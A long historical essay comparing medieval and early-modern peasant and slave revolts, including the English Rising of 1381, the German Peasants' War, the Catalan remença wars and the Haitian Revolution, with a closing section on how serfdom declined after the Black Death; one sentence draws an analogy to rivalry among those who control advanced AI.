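In 1381 King Richard II was fourteen and had at most a few hundred soldiers with him in the Tower of London. Many of his experienced commanders were abroad, and the nearest large army was guarding the north against the Scots. Only the king could legally call out the local militias, so many lords in the provinces did nothing. For two days the rebels were the strongest force in the capital.

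On 14 June Richard rode out to meet some of them at Mile End, east of the city. They asked him to abolish serfdom, surrender the officials they blamed for bad government and pardon everyone who had joined the rising. They also wanted no law except "the law of Winchester", which probably meant that villages should police themselves. Richard refused to hand over the officials but agreed to most of the rest, and his clerks began writing charters that ended serfdom. Many of the Essex rebels went home satisfied. Meanwhile about 400 others walked into the Tower through its open gates and beheaded Hales and the chancellor, Archbishop Simon Sudbury.

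Tyler and the Kentish rebels wanted more, and met the king at Smithfield the next day. According to the *Anonimalle Chronicle*, Tyler demanded an end to all lordship except the king's, and the division of the Church's land among the people. The chroniclers disagree on the details of what happened next, but an argument broke out and the mayor, William Walworth, stabbed Tyler. A royal squire then fatally wounded him. As the rebels prepared to shoot, Richard rode towards them and persuaded them to follow him to nearby fields. Walworth brought armed men from the city, and the crowd dispersed.

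The government soon had about 4,000 soldiers in London and sent forces out to the counties. Henry Despenser, the bishop of Norwich, had set off for Norfolk with eight men-at-arms and a few archers. He gathered more men on the way and beat the rebels at North Walsham on 25 or 26 June. When a delegation from Essex asked Richard to confirm what he had granted, he allegedly answered, "rustics you were and rustics you are still". On 30 June he ordered the serfs back to their old services, and on 2 July he revoked the charters. One judge had thirty-one people executed at Chelmsford. By November, the executions and the fighting had killed at least 1,500 rebels.

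Richard won mainly by making promises. He could not have beaten the rebels on 14 June, but his promises persuaded many of them to leave, and he went back on his word once he had an army. The rebels had some reason to trust him, since they blamed his ministers for their troubles, and their slogan paired King Richard with "the true commons".

Even if the rebels had suspected Richard II, they probably could not have held him to the charters. Thousands of them would have had to stay armed and fed in London while the harvest ripened at home. Their sticks, old swords and bows were good enough against a frightened garrison but not against Despenser's men.

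### Germany, 1524–25

The German Peasants' War was far bigger, with perhaps 300,000 people in arms. It spread across many small territories ruled by princes, abbots and cities. Many of these rulers had been raising rents, tightening serfdom and closing off common land. The first revolt broke out in 1524 at Stühlingen, near the Black Forest, where the countess of Lupfen had reportedly told her serfs to collect snail shells during the harvest so she could wind thread on them. Within days 1,200 peasants had drawn up a list of grievances and elected officers. By the following spring much of southern Germany was in revolt.

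The rebels formed regional bands. In March 1525 about fifty representatives of three bands from Upper Swabia (Baltringen, the Allgäu and Lake Constance) met in Memmingen. They founded a "Christian Association" and adopted a programme, the Twelve Articles. More than 25,000 copies were printed in two months.

In the articles, peasants sought emancipation and concessions, not the overthrow of their lords. Communities would choose their own clergy and spend part of the tithe (a church tax on crops) on public needs. Serfdom and the payment due at a tenant's death would end, rents and labour services would fall, and peasants would regain the use of woods, pastures and streams. Local lists of demands had similar priorities. Peasants objected to serfdom in 90 per cent of the hundreds of lists that historians have studied, and asked for lower rents in 72 per cent.

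Each band had companies of about 500 men, mostly under elected officers, and specialists in charge of guns, wagons and supplies. The men debated tactics and alliances in an assembly called the ring. They had handguns and some cannon but few horses, and they knew how to chain wagons into a fort. Men often served in rotation, sometimes for one week in four, while their neighbours did their farm work. This must have made it hard to train an army or keep it together for a long campaign.

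The rebels' main enemy in 1525 was the Swabian League, an alliance of southern princes, nobles and cities. Its commander, Georg Truchsess von Waldburg, began with too few troops. League members had trouble recruiting among their own peasants, who might have defected to the rebels, and many mercenaries were away fighting in Italy. So the League held back the Upper Swabian bands with talks and truces early that year while Waldburg hired soldiers. The emperor's victory at Pavia in February freed men from the Italian war.

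On 4 April Waldburg attacked about 4,000 peasants at Leipheim, near Ulm. They held a wagon fort between a wood and marshland. Waldburg opened talks, moved his troops into position during them, and then advanced with 1,500 horsemen, 7,000 foot soldiers and 18 field guns. When the peasants saw the size of this force, they began an orderly retreat. About half of them reached the town. Some 400 drowned in the Danube, and the cavalry killed another 500.

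The Lake Constance band was a harder target. It had around 12,000 men, many of them former mercenaries, and held strong ground near Weingarten, so Waldburg decided not to risk a battle. Under a treaty of 17 April, the band broke up and submitted its complaints to arbitration. The men went home with some hope of a settlement, and Waldburg was free to march north. He destroyed the peasant army of Württemberg at Böblingen on 12 May and a Franconian one at Königshofen on 2 June, then returned in July to defeat the remaining rebels in the Allgäu.

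Other princes fought their own campaigns. At Frankenhausen in Thuringia, the radical preacher Thomas Müntzer had joined a force of up to 8,000 rebels, who built a wagon fort on a hill above the town. Philip of Hesse, George of Saxony and their allies surrounded it and offered mercy if the rebels handed Müntzer over. The rebels were still undecided on 15 May when the princes' artillery opened fire. Accounts differ over whether a truce was still in force. The rebels ran for the town, and the soldiers killed perhaps 5,000 of them and lost only a handful of their own men. The princes captured, tortured and beheaded Müntzer. Two days after the battle, at Saverne in Alsace, the duke of Lorraine's troops massacred thousands of peasants who had surrendered and were leaving the town.

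Nobody knows how many people died in the whole war. The usual estimate is up to 100,000, though some writers put it higher and others at about 70,000. These round numbers rest on reports from people who could not have counted the bodies. About 900 people died at Leipheim, and it would take more than a hundred such battles to reach 100,000. The higher estimates therefore depend on how many people died in massacres in places such as Alsace, and in small fights and executions that left little record.

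Cavalry and artillery mattered more in 1525 than they had in England. A band without horsemen could not protect its flanks or retreat safely across open country, as the men at Leipheim discovered, and wagons gave poor shelter from cannon. But Waldburg also never faced more than a fraction of the rebels at once. His 8,500 men would have been badly outnumbered if the three Upper Swabian bands had fought together, as their association seemed to promise. The treaty at Weingarten was a sensible bargain for the men who made it, but much of the harm fell on peasants in Württemberg and Franconia, who had no part in it.

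The rebels also failed to use all their leverage. In the archbishopric of Salzburg, miners kept producing silver that paid for fresh mercenaries for the League. Martin Luther's turn against the rebels probably contributed little to their defeat. Many of them had borrowed his religious language, but his pamphlet urging the nobles to kill them like mad dogs appeared in May, when their armies were already losing.

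### How well peasants coordinated

Few historians would now put it as rudely as Flammermont did, but milder versions of his view lasted well into the twentieth century. Cohn finds one in the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that collective violence before the modern era was local and uncoordinated. The risings of 1358, 1381 and 1525 are strong evidence against that. The rebels elected officers, exchanged letters, held regional assemblies, timed a march on a capital from several counties and printed a common programme. The assumption in Borretti's formula that medieval peasants could not coordinate is therefore wrong.

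Still, peasants were better at starting a rising than at keeping one going. They could choose leaders and gather thousands of people, but they struggled to stay together after a partial success, to carry on without a leader, or to make one district refuse a good offer for the sake of another. Rulers exploited these weaknesses. Calle and Tyler both went to talks with a king and did not come back. Richard's charters separated the rebels who wanted only an end to serfdom from those who wanted to abolish lordship. Waldburg made peace with a band he might not have beaten, then fought weaker ones.

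A defender of the older view could fairly say that people who cannot stay together have failed to coordinate, whatever they managed at the start. But illiteracy and isolation, the usual explanation, would not account for that failure. Calle could write, and the Lake Constance band had formed an association with two other bands only weeks before it made its separate peace.

Faster messages might have saved some rebels, for instance by warning the Essex men that Tyler was dead and the king was raising troops. But they would not have made the king's promise binding, or given the Lake Constance men a reason to risk their lives for Franconia. These defeats are therefore more relevant to people with telephones than Borretti's formula suggests.

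The rulers' weakness also gave them a reason to bargain. Richard and the Swabian League both made their offers when they had too few soldiers, and the League worried that the peasants it recruited would change sides.

### What the rebels gained

The Jacques gained the least. No list of their demands survives. The dauphin's pardon protected many of them from prosecution, but it also covered the nobles who had killed their neighbours.

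The English government made a substantial concession by abandoning the poll tax, which had set off the rising, and later parliaments were reluctant to raise new taxes for the war in France. Local victories were less secure. Rebels at St Albans forced the abbot to sign away the abbey's rights on 16 June, but within weeks he had arrested their leader, William Grindecobbe, whom the king's judges sent to his death. Serfdom declined in England over the following century, though historians disagree about how much the rising contributed.

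Results in Germany varied by territory. In the Ortenau, a district on the upper Rhine, lords and peasants made a treaty at Renchen in May 1525 that took the Twelve Articles as its starting point. Tyrol's new law code of 1526 met some of the peasants' complaints. In both places the authorities had begun negotiating while the peasants were still a threat. The tenants of Kempten Abbey settled with their abbot only in 1526, after Waldburg had beaten them. The settlement limited some of the abbot's claims on his serfs, perhaps because he feared another rising or needed his tenants back at work.

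Such agreements covered only a small part of the area that had rebelled. In much of the rest, lords fined the survivors and went on collecting their dues. Some historians argue that the lords also kept raising rents, until by the 1570s rent and debt took 60 to 80 per cent of a peasant's harvest.

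## What was different where serfs, peasants and slaves won?

The serfs of Catalonia won an end to serfdom almost forty years before the German bands demanded one. In *Peasant Resistance in Medieval Europe*, Freedman calls their war the only large peasant revolt of the later Middle Ages to succeed. In other periods, the slaves of Haiti and the helots of Messenia escaped their masters for good, and the farmers of a small marshland republic on the North Sea kept lords out for about three centuries. A peasant's son in China drove out the Mongol dynasty, but most peasants gained much less than he did.

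### Catalonia, 1462–86

Catalans called their serfs remences, after the redemption payment a serf owed his lord for permission to leave. Remences made up about half the rural population of Old Catalonia, the part of Catalonia north and east of the river Llobregat. Redemption was one of six dues that even official documents called the "bad customs". Under another, a lord could take up to a third of a peasant's property if the peasant's wife committed adultery and left him. Others applied when a peasant married, had a fire, or died without a will or a male heir. Lords also had a legal right to mistreat their serfs, so a serf whose lord put him in irons or took his land could not appeal to the king's courts.

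The crown had objected to all this, on and off, since the 1380s. In 1388 King John I tried to abolish the servile dues. *Peasant agitation and civil war, 1388–1486* (Freedman, 2010) explains that John regarded servitude as long-lasting but not permanent. According to legend, Charlemagne had imposed it on the peasants' ancestors for failing to help him against the Muslims, and John had his archivist look for proof that the punishment had run out. In 1402 Queen Maria de Luna asked the pope, a relative, to free the serfs on Church land, and called their condition execrable. Neither attempt freed anybody. But Ferdinand of Antequera, who became king in 1412, took the nobles' side, as *Les guerres remences catalanes* notes.

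Kings had practical reasons to help the serfs as well as moral ones. When a lord had the right to mistreat a serf without appeal, the king could neither judge the case nor protect the serf, so abolishing that right would extend royal justice at the lords' expense. The serfs could also pay. In 1448 Alfonso V let them elect representatives and raise money to buy out the lords' rights, and about 20,000 peasants had representatives at the meetings that followed. They promised Alfonso a large sum, and he suspended the bad customs. This alarmed the lords, who were powerful in the Corts, the Catalan parliament.

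Early in 1462 the two sides tried to negotiate. The lords agreed to give up the right to mistreat their tenants and to stop making peasant women nurse the lords' children. The peasants also complained that lords claimed the right to sleep with a bride on her wedding night. The lords said they did not believe anyone had ever claimed such a right, but gave it up anyway. They refused to give up the bad customs, which brought in money and kept tenants on the land.

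By then the next king, John II, was in a quarrel with the Generalitat, a standing committee of the Corts, that was turning into civil war. Towns, nobles and parliament combined against John, and Freedman judges that John's survival depended largely on peasant armies. The serfs rose in the hills inland from Girona under Francesc de Verntallat, a minor nobleman. That summer the Generalitat's army besieged the queen and her ten-year-old son Ferdinand in Girona. Verntallat's men fought for her, and French troops relieved the city in July. The serfs knew the wooded valleys and could hold castles there, but they never had to beat the lords' army alone, because the king had professional soldiers too.

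John won the war in 1472. The serfs had sided with him for ten years, but he did very little for them beyond making Verntallat a viscount. Ferdinand, who succeeded him in 1479, treated them worse. At the Corts of 1480–81 he cancelled Alfonso's suspension and restored the lords' right to the bad customs, which left the serfs with no legal gain from the war. He later explained that members of the Corts had refused to finish their business unless he agreed, and he admitted these men were the peasants' opponents.

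A second rising in 1484 changed this. Its leader, Pere Joan Sala, was more radical than Verntallat and had no interest in a treaty with the king. Troops defeated him in March 1485, and the authorities executed him in Barcelona, but other peasants still held castles. In the autumn both sides agreed to let Ferdinand arbitrate. While he considered the case, peasants stormed more castles and wounded their defenders. Ferdinand was at war with Granada and could not easily spare an army for Catalonia.

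Ferdinand gave his ruling at the monastery of Guadalupe on 21 April 1486. *Sentencia arbitral de Guadalupe dada por Fernando el Católico, 1486* (Pérez Sarrión, 2024) reproduces the text. Ferdinand abolished the six bad customs and the lords' right to mistreat peasants. Peasants who had paid their debts could leave whenever they liked, with all their movable goods except the main vat. He also ended a long list of petty dues, including bread for the lord's dogs and chickens for his hawks, unless the lord had them in a written register. Even then, peasants had five years to prove that a lord had introduced the due by trickery or that it had started as a favour.

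The peasants had to pay for this. A household that had owed all six bad customs paid its lord 60 sous (3 pounds), or 3 sous a year until it could pay in full. One that had owed only some of them paid 10 sous for each. The rebels also owed the crown a fine of 50,000 pounds over ten years, and the lords and other victims 6,000 pounds in damages. If about 40,000 families were affected, as Pérez Sarrión estimates, the fine and damages would have averaged 28 sous per family, on top of the up to 60 sous for freedom. The average would be higher if there were fewer families. It would be a little lower for serfs if the other peasants who had helped them paid their share, as Ferdinand ordered.

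He sentenced named leaders to hang, though he kept the power to commute the sentences. The rest had to return the castles within ten days, swear homage to their lords and go on paying rents and tithes. Those who had stopped paying since 1480 had to pay off the arrears gradually. In this report's terms, the Catalans won emancipation but left the lords in place.

The crown never restored serfdom, and in 1493 it extended the terms to Roussillon, which it had just recovered from France. Pérez Sarrión argues that inflation made the fixed payments lighter over the next three centuries, so peasants with secure farms kept more of what they grew and had a reason to improve the land. But Freedman's *Dues guerres pageses* cites research by Eva Serra which found that the ruling did not significantly improve the economic position of poorer peasants.

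That article compares the Catalan war with the German one of 1525 to explain why only the Catalans won. Royal authority had collapsed further in Catalonia, and its peasants had a longer history of active resistance. But Freedman gives most weight to doubts about serfdom among the Catalan elite. Even jurists who defended serfdom admitted that it went against natural law, and one wrote in about 1439 that neither king nor parliament could legitimately permit lords to mistreat their tenants.

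Doubts about serfdom cannot explain when it ended, since educated Catalans had held them for a century without freeing anyone. Ferdinand restored the bad customs during a lull between the two risings and abolished them five years later, when peasants held castles. The doubts probably had more effect on the form of the settlement. The king and the lords could accept an end to serfdom because they already half believed it was wrong, and because the rebels were not asking them to give up lordship itself.

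Ferdinand could have broken his word, as Richard II had in 1381, but he had less to gain by doing so. The crown would collect 5,000 pounds a year for ten years, and the serfs could now bring complaints of mistreatment to royal officials. The lords had agreed to the arbitration in advance and received compensation. The peasants had also gone back to war once before, after a king disappointed them.

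### Dithmarschen, 1500–59

Dithmarschen was a district of marsh and low sandy ridges on the coast of Holstein, in what is now northern Germany. Its farmers had governed themselves since the thirteenth century, with the archbishop of Bremen as a mostly nominal overlord. They were not serfs and had no lords to remove; they fought to keep lords out. Their wars are good evidence of what armed farmers could do to a royal army, but not of what serfs could do.

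King John of Denmark and his brother Frederick, who ruled Holstein jointly, invaded Dithmarschen in February 1500 with about 12,000 men. The force included 4,000 mercenaries, 2,000 armoured horsemen and a strong artillery train. The Dithmarschers had perhaps 6,000 men and no outside army to help them.

On 17 February the invaders marched north from Meldorf towards Hemmingstedt on a narrow raised road with deep ditches on both sides. The weather was wet, and the farmers had opened the sluices to flood the fields. During the night the farmers' commander, Wulf Isebrand, had built an earthwork across the road and put guns behind it. When the head of the column stopped there, the rest of the army was stuck behind it. The horsemen had no firm ground to charge on, and the invaders could not get most of their guns into position. The farmers wore little armour and were used to vaulting ditches with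 poles, so they could attack the column from the side.

According to the usual figures for Hemmingstedt, the invaders lost 7,000 dead, including 360 nobles, and the farmers only 60. The victors had every reason to exaggerate, and the totals may be well off, but the royal army certainly collapsed. It was more heavily equipped than the farmers, but it could not retreat. At Leipheim in 1525, by contrast, cavalry and cannon succeeded against peasants caught retreating across open country.

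The victory protected Dithmarschen for 59 years. It also encouraged John's opponents in Sweden, who rebelled the next year and gave him a more urgent war. In 1559 Frederick's grandson, now King Frederick II, invaded again with two of his uncles. They came in early summer, when the ground was firmer, with an experienced general, Johann Rantzau. He took Meldorf and the main town, Heide, and the Dithmarschers surrendered after about a month.

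Even then, the conquerors did not turn them into serfs. The farmers swore allegiance and paid taxes, but they kept their land and much of their local law. Their long record of defending themselves may have helped them get these terms, though a ruler who wanted revenue also had good reason not to ruin prosperous farms.

### Haiti, 1791–1804

Saint-Domingue, as Haiti was then called, was France's richest colony. About half a million enslaved people grew its sugar and coffee, and they lived among only about 30,000 whites and nearly as many free people of colour. Their numbers alone had not been enough to free them in a century of French rule. In 1791 the free population was badly divided. The revolution in France had set royalists against revolutionaries, and white colonists were fighting over political rights with free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves.

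The revolt began on the northern plain in August 1791, after leaders from many plantations had met to plan it. Within weeks the rebels had burned hundreds of estates. Many of the rebels had been born in Africa, and some had fought in wars there, particularly in the kingdom of Kongo. They fought in small groups from rough ground and withdrew into the mountains when French columns advanced.

At the end of the year, the rebels' main leaders offered to help send everyone else back to the plantations in return for freedom for themselves and a few hundred others. Similar deals had divided peasant armies in Europe. But the colonial assembly refused to bargain, which left the rebels with no reason to stop.

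The rebels got much better terms once the empires were at war with each other. Spain, which held the eastern part of the island, went to war with France in 1793, hired the rebel leaders, including Toussaint Louverture, as officers, and supplied weapons and uniforms. The French republic's commissioner in the north, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, had very few reliable troops to face a Spanish attack, a royalist revolt and an expected British landing. In June he and a colleague offered freedom to slaves who would fight for the republic, and in August he freed all the slaves in the north. The government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French empire in February 1794. Toussaint changed sides a few months later and took several thousand trained soldiers with him.

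The first emancipation was therefore partly a French wartime measure. Sonthonax opposed slavery on principle, but he moved as fast as he did because he needed soldiers. He needed soldiers only because the rebels were already in arms and another power was recruiting them.

British troops landed in September 1793 at the invitation of planters who wanted slavery back. They held several ports until 1798, when they left because of Toussaint's campaigns and disease. More than half the soldiers Britain sent to the colony died there, mostly from disease. By 1801 Toussaint governed the whole island, still nominally for France, with an army of around 20,000.

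Napoleon Bonaparte wanted to regain direct control of Saint-Domingue. In October 1801 preliminary peace terms with Britain reopened the Atlantic to French fleets, and he sent about 31,000 soldiers under his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc. They arrived early in 1802 and did well at first. The French suffered some 1,500 casualties taking the small fort of Crête-à-Pierrot in March, but by May Toussaint and his chief generals had surrendered, and Leclerc had taken most of their troops into his own army. In June a French general invited Toussaint to a meeting and arrested him. Toussaint died in a French prison the next April.

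Charles of Navarre had ended the Jacquerie by playing the same trick on Guillaume Calle. It did not end the war in Saint-Domingue, because there were other experienced commanders and thousands of trained soldiers, and many small bands in the mountains had never surrendered. That summer news arrived that the French were restoring slavery on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Leclerc was also trying to confiscate people's guns, and yellow fever was killing his men faster than ships could bring replacements. The turning point came in October 1802, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines, Alexandre Pétion and Henri Christophe, all generals serving under Leclerc, turned their regiments against him. Leclerc died of the fever in November. Britain went back to war with France in May 1803, and its navy cut off French supplies and reinforcements. Dessalines beat the last large French force at Vertières later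 that year and declared independence on 1 January 1804.

Yellow fever certainly caused many of the deaths in Napoleon's expedition. People who grew up in the Caribbean had often caught it as children and become immune, while new arrivals from Europe had no immunity. The expedition lost an estimated 35,000 to 40,000 men, more than Napoleon had sent in the first fleet. The historian J. R. McNeill treats the combination of the disease and the former slaves' resistance as decisive.

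Guadeloupe suggests how much the resistance in Saint-Domingue mattered. In May 1802 about 3,500 French soldiers landed on Guadeloupe to disarm its black troops. They met fierce fighting, won within weeks and restored slavery. Their commander died of yellow fever that September, but the French kept the island. The comparison is imperfect because Guadeloupe had about a fifth of Saint-Domingue's population and far fewer trained soldiers. But fever helped rebels who could still fight when the rainy season came, and those on Guadeloupe had already been defeated.

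None of the other causes was clearly enough alone, either. Divisions among the French gave the slaves a chance to revolt, and the Spanish and British invasions forced France to offer them freedom. By 1802 the former slaves had an army that could hold out until fever had weakened the French. The final British blockade probably shortened the war, though the French were already losing.

Haiti's slaves overthrew their rulers, and slavery never returned. Perhaps 200,000 black people died in the struggle, and in 1804 Dessalines ordered the massacre of most of the French who remained. Toussaint and several of his successors limited the former slaves' freedom by forcing them to keep working on plantations, now for a share of the crop, because exports paid for the army. In 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs in compensation for its colonists. It later reduced the total to 90 million,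 but Haitians spent decades paying the debt. Like the Catalan serfs, the Haitians paid their former masters for freedom, even though they had defeated those masters completely.

### Messenia, 370–369 BC

Sparta conquered Messenia, the fertile region west of its territory, in the eighth and seventh centuries BC, and turned most of its people into helots. Their harvests supported Spartan citizens, who could then train for war full time. The Messenians tried to free themselves at least twice before they succeeded. A long war in the seventh century failed. After an earthquake devastated Sparta in about 464 BC, they rebelled again and held out on Mount Ithome for several years, perhaps as many as ten.

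The Spartans could not storm the mountain, and the rebels were too weak to drive them out of Messenia. Sparta eventually let the rebels leave on condition that they never return, and Athens resettled them at Naupactus, across the Gulf of Corinth. Some Messenians escaped through this form of exit, but those who stayed remained helots for another three generations.

In those years Sparta ran short of citizens. Herodotus says it had 8,000 men of military age in 480 BC, and by 371 it probably had fewer than 1,500. In July 371, at Leuctra in central Greece, the Theban general Epaminondas massed his best infantry about fifty ranks deep opposite the Spartans, who stood no more than twelve deep. About 400 of the 700 Spartan citizens in the battle died.

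Several of Sparta's allies then deserted it. In the winter of 370–369 Epaminondas led a large coalition into Spartan territory. He did not capture Sparta, but he went on to Messenia, freed its helots and helped them build a fortified city, Messene, on the slopes of Ithome. Descendants of the exiles returned to live there. Xenophon, a historian who admired Sparta, wrote that the helots had all revolted, so they probably did not just wait for the Thebans to free them. But the balance of force had already changed at Leuctra, where the helots had no army of their own.

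Thebes had a strategic reason to free the Messenian helots. Without Messenian farms, Sparta could support fewer full-time soldiers and would be less likely to threaten Thebes again. This reason did not extend to the helots of Laconia, Sparta's home territory, who remained helots for well over a century more. During the invasion, the Spartans had offered freedom to helots who would defend the city, and according to Xenophon more than 6,000 enlisted, enough to worry the Spartans.

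Sparta refused to recognise Messenian independence but never managed to end it, partly because Messene had walls and Sparta was short of soldiers. Messenia remained outside Spartan control until Rome took over Greece in 146 BC, more than two hundred years after the Messenians won their independence.

### China, 1352–68

Zhu Yuanzhang came from a family of poor tenant farmers in Anhui province. In 1344 an epidemic, locusts and drought killed most of them. He entered a Buddhist monastery, which soon sent him out to beg. In 1352 he joined the Red Turbans, a religious movement in revolt against China's Mongol dynasty, the Yuan, and within a year he had his own command.

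Zhu Yuanzhang took Nanjing in 1356 and spent most of the next eleven years fighting other rebel leaders for control of the Yangtze valley. He had time to do this because the Yuan emperor had dismissed his ablest minister in the middle of a successful campaign in 1354, and from then on Yuan generals in the north often fought each other. Zhu destroyed the fleet of his strongest rival, Chen Youliang, on Lake Poyang in 1363, and conquered the rich cities around Suzhou in 1367. In January 1368 he declared himself the first emperor of the Ming dynasty. His army captured the Yuan capital, now Beijing, later that year, and the Mongol court fled to the steppe.

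A peasant had overthrown the rulers of the largest country in the world, and his family kept the throne until 1644. But the peasantry as a whole had not taken power. By 1368 Zhu commanded professional armies and had scholars from landowning families as advisers. He had also turned against the religious ideas of the Red Turbans, which might have inspired another rebellion.

Zhu Yuanzhang, the peasant who became emperor of China, confiscated estates around Suzhou, moved wealthy families off their land and settled poor farmers in areas that the wars had emptied. But private landowning survived and tenants still paid rent. Zhu made large landowners responsible for collecting the grain tax, bound many families to hereditary occupations and required people to get a permit before travelling far from home. Catalan peasants didn't remove any rulers, but they gained the freedom to leave their lords'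 land.

### Comparing the cases

The table covers only the period of each victory. "Outside ally" means a power outside the dependent class, including a king who sided with serfs against their lords.

| Case | Level of success | Outside ally | Split among rulers | Own weapons | Defensible terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia, 1462–86 | Emancipation, permanent | Yes: the crown | Yes: king against lords and parliament | Yes | Yes: hills and castles |
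| Dithmarschen, 1500 | Kept rulers out for 59 years | No | No | Yes | Yes: marsh |
| Haiti, 1791–1804 | Overthrow, permanent | Yes: Spain, the French republic, then Britain at sea | Yes | Yes | Yes: mountains |
| Messenia, 370–369 BC | Overthrow, for over 200 years | Yes: Thebes | Partly: Sparta's allies deserted | Few at first | Yes: Mount Ithome |
| China, 1352–68 | Overthrow of the dynasty, but not the landowners | No foreign one, but landowners joined Zhu | Yes | Yes | Partly: the Yangtze |

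The clearest pattern is that the rulers were fighting each other or another strong army as well as the people below them. This was true in every case except Dithmarschen. The rebels were armed nearly as often, though the Messenians had few weapons until after Thebes had broken the Spartan army.

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing the same people at different times. The helots had Mount Ithome in the 460s and again in 369, but only the second time had another army beaten Sparta in the field. Dithmarschen's farmers had their marsh in both 1500 and 1559, but they lost the second time, when the attack was better prepared and the season drier. The Catalan peasants had the king as an ally from 1462 but got nothing permanent from him until they rose again in the 1480s. In these cases, neither good ground nor an ally was enough by itself.

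Hungary's peasant rebels had weapons but no ally, and they lost. In 1514 the archbishop of Esztergom organised a crusade against the Turks, and an army made up largely of peasants assembled under a frontier captain, György Dózsa. The men were angry that nobles had stayed at home and were trying to stop their tenants from joining, so they turned on the nobles. Freedman points out that, like the Catalans, they were well organised for war, resented serfdom, and had an unpopular foreign king who was at odds with his nobility. They beat a force of nobles on 24 May, but an alliance with the king was never possible. In July the governor of Transylvania, János Zápolya, destroyed Dózsa's army, and the nobles then imposed a servitude that officially lasted until 1848.

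Division among the rulers did not always help rebels either. The French elite was also divided in 1358, and Charles of Navarre might have used the Jacques as John II later used the remences, but he massacred them instead. Perhaps a divided elite helps rebels only if one side needs them more than it fears them. The Jacques were killing nobles, and Charles's support came from nobles. The remences wanted an end to serfdom but accepted lordship, so a king could fight beside them without frightening every landowner he might need later. If this is right, rivalry among those who control advanced AI would help the public only if one of them needed something from the public.

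Allies also limited what the rebels could win. Ferdinand preserved the lords' rents, and Thebes left the Laconian helots in bondage. Haiti's slaves won the most, partly because they stopped depending on any one ally. They fought for Spain while it armed them, for France once it had freed them, and against France when it threatened to enslave them again.

The winners also generally had longer to organise. Calle's army lasted less than a month, while the Catalan conflict went on for 24 years, the Haitian one for 12 and Zhu's rise for 16. The winners had time to train soldiers, raise money and replace leaders who died, which the German bands never had. It is hard to know how much this time contributed to their success, though, because a revolt that rulers crush at once is short by definition.

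Five cases cannot establish which of these conditions a revolt needs. Even if each of the four conditions in the table is simply present or absent, they can combine in sixteen ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. The cases were also chosen because the rebels won. Many defeated rebels had hills, weapons or quarrelling masters too, but we can't learn how many from a list of victories. Freedman reports a count of 59 peasant risings in the German Empire alone between 1336 and 1525. To learn how much each condition improved the odds, a historian would have to record whether it was present in the losing revolts as well.

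The victories show that a dependent labour class could sometimes overthrow its rulers. They may also be less rare than lists of revolts suggest. Freedman notes that historians do not count the Swiss wars against the Habsburgs, or Dithmarschen's against the Danes, as peasant revolts, because the peasants won and other powers eventually recognised their governments.

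## How did serfdom end if most revolts failed?

Most of Europe's serfs became free without winning a war. In England serfdom dwindled between about 1300 and 1500, according to *The Decline of Serfdom in Late Medieval England*, and no parliament ever abolished it. English peasants' position improved largely because the Black Death left lords short of workers. Lords in eastern Europe were short of workers too, yet peasants there lost their freedom, and historians still argue about why. Serfdom began much later in Russia, where the tsar ended it by decree in 1861.

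### England after the Black Death

Plague reached England in 1348 and came back in 1361, 1369 and 1375. Bailey (2025), in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*, estimates that the population fell from 5.5 million in the mid-1340s to about 2.5 million in the mid-1370s. Before the plague, many villagers had too little land and work. Afterwards, holdings stood empty, and anyone who could plough or reap could ask for higher wages.

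Edward III's government tried to stop workers from demanding higher pay. It issued an emergency ordinance in June 1349, while people were still dying of plague, and Parliament strengthened it in February 1351. According to the preamble to *The Statute of Labourers, 1351*, workers were demanding two or three times their old pay. The statute capped wages at their 1346–47 level, which meant no more than five pence an acre for a mower and three pence a day for a master carpenter. Farm servants had to work by the year instead of the day, and they could not leave their village for summer work if someone there would hire them at the legal rate. Anyone who refused to swear obedience went to gaol or spent at least three days in the stocks, which every village had to build by Whitsun. If a worker fled to another county, the sheriff there had to arrest him.

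People soon found ways around the law. In Lincolnshire in 1373, John Julian and two other men charged eight pence an acre for mowing, and each made three shillings and four pence more than the statute allowed. Alice Redhed left her employer in the autumn of 1374 because she could earn more outside the town. That year John Gale lured a servant away from Walter Hardegray by offering him food and a mark (thirteen shillings and four pence) a year. Both Gale and the servant were breaking the law. Landowners as a class wanted low wages, but each also wanted his own harvest brought in. The wage cap mainly helped small landlords, whom great lords could otherwise outbid.

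The government had hardly any staff to enforce the statute, so it relied on unpaid jurors and constables to report their neighbours. They had a good reason to do so in the early 1350s, because the fines went towards their community's taxes. Royal justices collected more than £84 from offenders in Colchester in 1352. The government withdrew this incentive later in the decade, and enforcement weakened.

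Bailey also checked the surviving court records of eight manors between 1350 and 1400, most of them belonging to powerful lords who hired a lot of labour. Only the court at Brandon, in Suffolk, prosecuted anyone under the statute. It fined thirteen people in fifty years for leaving at harvest, eleven of them on one occasion in 1396. Eight manors are a small sample, and the king's justices kept hearing cases in their own sessions. Still, lords united in holding wages down would surely have used their own courts more often.

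Wages rose by more than half between the early 1340s and the early 1370s. The daily pay of a thatcher and his mate, for example, rose from 3.5 pence to 5.7. Food was expensive for much of that time, so workers were not much better off until grain prices fell in the later 1370s.

Cheap grain and expensive labour then changed what lords wanted from their serfs. Growing crops on the demesne no longer paid well, so in the decades around 1400 most great lords leased it out and lived on the rent. A lord who grew no grain had little use for unpaid work at harvest. Lords also had empty holdings to fill, and tenants could refuse land that came with servile dues, so lords increasingly offered it for a money rent instead. The tenant received a copy of the entry in the court's records as proof of title, and the tenure became known as copyhold.

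Few lords formally freed any serfs. Serf families died out, took land on the new terms, or moved away as the Essex runaways had, and by 1500 few serfs remained. The rising of 1381 may have made some lords accept the change sooner, but the same change happened on manors that had not rebelled.

### Why eastern Europe went the other way

Many peasants east of the river Elbe had been fairly free in the Middle Ages. From the fifteenth century, lords from Prussia to Russia took away their right to leave and made them work more days without pay. Historians call this the "second serfdom". Land was plentiful and labour scarce in these regions, conditions that had helped peasants in England to bargain.

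The argument over this difference is known as the Brenner debate, after the historian Robert Brenner. Before him, M. M. Postan and the economists Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas had attributed the decline of western serfdom to falling population. In their account, as Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarises it, the plague opened up vacant farms and jobs in urban workshops, so serfs had somewhere better to go. Brenner objected in 1976 that population had also fallen in the east, where serfdom grew. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a paper on serfdom in the Baltic, states more precisely that coercion declined in the west after a share of plague deaths comparable to that in the east.

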